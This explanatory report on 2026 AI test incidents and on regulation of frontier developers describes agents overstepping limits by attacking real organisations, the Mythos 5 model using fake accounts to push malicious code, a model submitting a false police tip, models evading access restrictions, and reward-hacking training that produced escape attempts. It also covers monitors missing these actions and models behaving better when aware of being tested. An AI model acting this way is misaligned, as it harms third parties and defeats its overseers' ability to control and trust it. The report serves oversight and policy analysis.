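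The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The agent in nine of those ten runs was Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

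According to the legal news service Out-Law, UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests two days before this one began, but the halt evidently did not apply to the institute's work with the same model.

Anthropic took longer to find a less serious incident. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

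| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 |
| Three other Claude models | April onward | July 24 | July 30 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |
| UK AISI test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | August 4 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell them. Slow detection was therefore the larger problem, though nine days is still a long time to wait before telling the police about false evidence. A spam filter had kept the tip from investigators, and the police did not know it existed until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

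### What the developers changed

Before July, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. It built a monitor that can block an action in real time, end the task and alert a person. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

The company asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new practices. Cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent that cannot finish a task is more likely to look elsewhere for a solution. The instructions should state what the model must not do, instead of claiming that something is impossible.

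These corrections initially left other tests with internet access. On October 9 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the false tip and other cases of models acting on outside websites without permission. Some models had worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and others had evaded a limit on their web access. The company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until further notice. Starting with the tests most likely to cause serious harm was sensible, but any agent that could fill in a form on a real website needed some of the same precautions.

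UK AISI also corrected its procedures, and no longer gives models internet access by default in cybersecurity tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute was adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior.

### Finding causes without a settled theory

Specialists largely understand the engineering needed to keep a model off the internet, but it is much harder to explain why the model attacked a real company, and Anthropic's first explanation did not last.

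In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. By September, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company also judged Claude reckless because it kept pursuing a narrow task when doing so could cause harm.

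Anthropic changed its view after running experiments. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw, a method that resembles Camp Detrick's re-enactments of accidents. When the edits made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

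Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran separate simulations at UK AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Similar problems appeared in other companies' models but were especially prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advised testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

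Anthropic also tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce dangerous behavior, but it does not establish that this caused the summer's incidents. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

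Expertise can therefore make up for some of the missing theory. It lets a developer reject a bad explanation and identify conditions that make a failure more likely, but it does not yet let anyone reliably predict a new failure. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed that its models were this badly misaligned, partly because Anthropic had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

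Monitoring has the same problem. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they classified the targets as simulated. Supervisors on the USS Hampton similarly relied on test records that the crew had falsified. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before the model takes it, reliably caught behavior like that in the Mythos 5 incident.

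### Written arguments and dismissed warnings

Some of Anthropic's habits resemble those of the better historical programs. Its training environments must now meet an agreed specification, and it writes long arguments about the risks of its models. Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report divided its argument into claims about earlier models, training incentives and test results, so a critic can dispute one claim without guessing how the company reached its conclusion.

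Anthropic's published accounts describe monitoring teams, environment owners and reviewers, but no rule like the one at Naval Reactors, which requires authors to record and answer objections. Automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

The company responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It would help to know whether a second specialist must agree to a dismissal and whether reviewers must record their reasons. Checking a false alarm takes time, so people under pressure to produce new environments have a reason to dismiss too many warnings. The Portsmouth shipyard faced a similar choice over whether to do the extra work of testing the Thresher's joints further.

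### Lessons that crossed company lines

OpenAI's disclosure led to a search at Anthropic, a direct competitor, within two days. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. It later used details OpenAI had published to build simulations of the Hugging Face attack and test its own models. Airlines had no comparable way to pass on warnings before the crash of TWA Flight 514.

The lesson spread because OpenAI chose to publish it. The UK test that began four days after the disclosure did not reflect it, although four days is a short time for a separate organization to redesign its tests. The programmer Simon Willison still had reason to introduce the UK report with "It happened again" (Willison (2026)).

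It is harder to establish how much OpenAI, Google and Meta changed after reading about incidents elsewhere. OpenAI published its own article about the UK test on August 4, the day the institute disclosed it, according to the reading list in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. The article shows that OpenAI knows about the problem, but learning from it would require changing its tests or training. Irregular has promised a white paper, which could be especially useful if other developers buy similar tests from Irregular.

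Developers could also share such lessons privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A technical report from the forum lists information sharing and early-warning systems among the ways to reduce risk, but it leaves out risk governance and safety culture.

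The agreement gives companies a way to share lessons, but the clearest example of a lesson reaching a competitor in 2026 came from a public post. If AI developers had a shared reporting system like aviation's, reports could describe a faulty test without naming who was affected or revealing how a developer trains its models.

### Candor or weak learning

The disclosures are encouraging signs of candor. The victims Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the attacks, so the company might have been able to keep the attacks secret. It also publicly withdrew an explanation that had made its models look better and reported incidents that had done little damage. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praises UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI for their openness. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its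 models. Regular reports of smaller problems are closer than occasional accounts of disasters to what Naval Reactors collects.

Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models. That may explain some of the attention they received, but neither a small model's useless tip about a murder nor an admission that pre-release audits failed would do much to advertise powerful models.

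Published reports also contain less than a program's internal reports would. Anthropic chose what to disclose, and it did not name the organizations in the October cases because, it said, they had asked it not to and naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. In July it said it followed a "blameless postmortem culture", but it was explaining why it took responsibility instead of blaming its partner. Readers cannot tell from the phrase what happens to an engineer who reports a mistake that delays a release.

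The less favorable reading is that developers are good at describing failures but worse at preventing them. Before the incidents, Anthropic had reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in the system cards it publishes with new models. A failure that a program's own staff have already described is a warning sign, as it was at Savannah River and Chernobyl. But Anthropic's earlier reports did not include a simple fix that the company then neglected.

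Most of the dated incidents happened before OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, so they show that developers had been slow to notice a hazard, not that they ignored a lesson from a competitor. Developers have made quick progress in keeping dangerous tests away from real systems, but progress on the models themselves is less certain. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

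Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The other explanation is that the models were more aware of being tested. If that is right, a lower rate of harmful behavior in tests could give developers confidence in a correction that has not worked.

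## What outsiders can see and compel at AI developers

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins came from the companies, which largely chose when to disclose it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to say that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

Outsiders who don't want to rely on a company's goodwill need the power to learn facts, to demand an answer and to stop work. They can have some of these powers without the others. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, could read classified files and make the energy secretary reply in public, but it could not close a building.

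Three laws matter most for frontier developers: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice on how to comply. The US government has no comparable law, but it still kept models from customers in June 2026. The table rates each instrument as of early December 2026 and includes the nuclear safety board for comparison.

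| Instrument | Learn facts | Demand an answer | Stop work | Reach internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Partial: incident reports and risk summaries, without the underlying data | Weak: a company need not reply to criticism | None | Yes, but the threshold for some duties is vague |
| RAISE Act | Partial: much the same, plus a register of developers | Weak | None on safety grounds | Yes, with the same vagueness |
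| EU AI Act and code | Strong on paper: officials can request information and evaluate models | Strong: backed by fines | Partial: officials can take a model off the EU market | Disputed |
| US pre-release review | Unclear: the rules are secret | Unclear | Partial: government pressure has limited a release | Doubtful: it centers on release |
| US export controls | None | None | Strong in June 2026, on a disputed legal basis | Unclear |
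| Reviewers invited by a company | Often strong, on the company's terms | None | None | Yes |
| Nuclear safety board | Strong in law, though DOE now withholds documents | Strong, but only with a quorum | None | Yes: it oversees work inside the plants |

### Risk summaries for two states

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identified three weaknesses in how frontier AI rules treated models that only a company's staff can use. It was often unclear whether a rule applied, companies' risk assessments could go out of date between deadlines, and regulators could not find out for themselves which internal models existed.

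SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their models, such as using an unreleased model to write training code. A company's published safety framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send a summary of any such assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

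The law does not define "extensively", so the company could argue that a few hundred engineers are still only trying the model out. If the company retrained the model every day in February and connected it to new tools, the model could be much more capable by March, but the company decides which changes are large enough to report sooner. The state receives a summary without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check it. By contrast, staff at Naval Reactors' headquarters read the original incident reports, including those about blown fuses.

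The public learns even less. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it is about to make the model available to a third party. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, according to a California Legislature digest. From January 2027, however, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the incident details. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The owner of a hacked website could do so, but only after noticing the hack.

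New York's law is nearly identical, but it requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. Kwon and Casper think this partly solves a circular problem, in which a regulator needs facts about a company to show that the law covers it, but can't demand those facts until it has done so. New York will learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which models they use internally. The law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

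California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315, which both start in 2027, will normally give them 72 hours.

The summer's break-ins were the first serious test of these definitions, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the reporting threshold. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control, so an agent that hacks a software company but hurts nobody may not count. The states will not hear about many of the near misses most useful for learning.

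Shorter deadlines also can't speed up detection, because they run from when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false police tip, so a 72-hour rule would have shortened the nine days that followed by at most six.

Ordinary criminal law doesn't fill the gap either, although environmental law did at Rocky Flats. The main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta argue that a responsible party is hard to identify when an AI system acts by itself.

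### Europe's stronger powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate advanced models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that market restrictions are among the law's strongest tools, but that a company could respond by shutting down the model and using a different one.

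The Commission may also struggle to use these powers fast enough to keep up with AI development. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Those staff will need to be able to challenge a developer's researchers, which DOE's safety branch could not do at Savannah River.

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment depends on how courts read a few phrases. The Act applies when someone places a product on the market or puts it into service, and putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Engineers usually have to connect a model to tools and data before staff can use it, and doing so makes the model part of an AI system. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act covers most internal models in operational use in the EU.

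Even on that reading, officials would learn less about an internal model than about a public one. The code of practice requires a detailed report, with test results, only when a company places a model on the market. For a model kept internal, the Commission would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. It could request more information, but it would need to know what to ask for.

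Since Kwon and Casper wrote, the Commission has told Soares that developers must assess and reduce risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing, because the Act is a law about products.

### The research exemption

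The first test of that disagreement may come soon. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their summer incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

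Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. On their view, an agent that escapes from a cybersecurity exercise is still part of an exempt test, even if it breaks into a real company's systems.

Kwon and Casper read the exemption more narrowly, as covering only work before any deployment, so it may not protect a model that employees already rely on. A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they argue that using AI to speed up commercial development should not qualify. The testing exemption also does not cover tests under real-world conditions, though that phrase fits planned trials better than accidental escapes.

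The lawyers' argument is most convincing for a new model that nobody uses outside the test, and would be harder to make for one already on sale when it broke out. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that officials could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That approach focuses on the company's precautions, which it could have changed before the test, rather than on whether the agent was technically a product.

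A second dispute is over which incidents companies had to report. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The usual definition involves death, injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or serious damage to property, so Fischer and Presta doubt that it covers the attack on Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report that attack but that companies might not have to report future incidents. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

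OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that the company did not file a formal report about an earlier case in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The AI Office knew about that case and was in contact with the company. A cautious developer could report every such event, but vague rules give it little reason to.

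### Washington's secret rules

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a license. An analysis in Just Security argues that a mandatory system would have needed authority from Congress.

Within days, the government came much closer to regulation when the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations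 (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

The government showed that it could stop a release quickly, but its legal basis was weak. Export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this applies to a chatbot, because its future answers do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The government might have tried adding the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had scrapped the rule that would have created the relevant category.

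Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal arbitrary. The trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not a formal test or an agreed threshold. Even if the government was right about the danger, developers could learn little from the decision about what to do differently.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote that outsiders did not know basic facts about it, such as which models it covers and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments.

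A review just before release would also come late for internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so a 30-day window would have covered only the last month. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a review tied to release might never have covered it. A Senate bill from September 2025 would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the files that make up a trained model) on request. But Kwon and Casper note that the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the company.

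### What secret oversight can do

Secrecy has advantages for a reviewer. Government scientists can compare a model's answers about weapons with classified knowledge, and companies may share more information if competitors will never see it. GAO's review of Naval Reactors shows that outsiders can check a secret program without publishing its designs.

But GAO did not belong to the program it audited, and it published its conclusions. When the government keeps both its rules and its results secret, other developers can't learn which fault delayed a model and check their own models for it. Secrecy also keeps employees who can't read the rules from knowing when their company is breaking them.

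Public rules would let outside experts find weaknesses before companies exploit them. For example, the government may review only models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Tech Policy Press warns that further training can change a model's abilities while using very little extra computing power, so a company could stay under the limit. Officials may already have thought of this, but nobody outside can check.

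Secret decisions are also hard to tell apart from political ones. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic before June, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the withdrawal was about safety or an attempt to hurt a company that officials disliked. Publishing the threshold and a short explanation would give a court or Congress a basis for judging the decision without revealing how to misuse the model.

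### Protection for insiders

Outsiders can detect few signs of internal models, so employees may be the only people able to report that a company has misled its overseers. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them every month on the investigation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as filling a void left by Congress.

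It protects a fairly narrow group. An engineer who builds training exercises might be the first to notice that a model is learning to cheat, but might not have a safety job. California's general whistleblower law would give the engineer some protection for reporting illegal conduct, but training a model badly may be dangerous without being illegal.

New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to federal officials, Congress or their own company.

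Whistleblowers risk their careers even when the law protects them. Kwon and Casper also note that a whistleblower must recognize a problem and understand that it matters to a regulator. The report must then reach someone who can act on it, and DuPont's list of reactor incidents did not reach such a person for three years.

### Access by invitation

Outside reviewers have learned the most about internal models when developers invited them in. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring's coverage. OpenAI also allowed a third-party investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

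These reviews can cover unreleased models without waiting for a court to interpret a statute, and the reviewers have the technical knowledge to question what they see. The NRC similarly reviews Naval Reactors' designs by invitation, and its reviews have led to changes. Both arrangements depend on the host wanting criticism, and a company that is hiding something or is in a hurry can decline the next review.

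In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for four layers of protection, including independent audits, and leaves room for later legislation, but is only "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." DOE had roughly the same arrangement at the time of the P-reactor start-up, when it policed itself with an outside adviser. The audits could still be valuable if the auditors choose what to examine and publish what they find.

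### A board that had to be answered

No one in the United States can do for AI what the nuclear safety board, at its best, did for the weapons plants. The energy secretary had to respond publicly to the board's recommendations by a deadline. California's law does not require an AI developer to answer criticism from officials who find its summary unconvincing, and a developer can ignore METR's published criticism of its monitoring.

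The European Commission has more power than the board ever had, because it can fine companies and take models off the market. But it has had these powers only since August and has not yet used them to settle a major case. The board had decades to learn about a fixed set of buildings. Taking a model off the market is also a poor response to a flaw in an internal test. Requiring the company to answer publicly could be more useful in that case, because officials could do so before proving that anyone broke the law.

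The summer's incidents suggest how that might have worked. Anthropic took its cybersecurity tests offline in July but left other tests connected to the internet until October. In August, a body like the board could have asked every developer which of its other tests could still reach real websites, and why. It could not have ordered anyone to disconnect them, but each company would have had to check and give an answer under its own name.

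Such a system can fail, as it did when the board lost its quorum and its access to documents. But the law still required the board to tell Congress when DOE refused its requests. If an AI developer stops inviting a reviewer, the reviewer has no similar right to see the documents, and no one has to report that the visits have ended.
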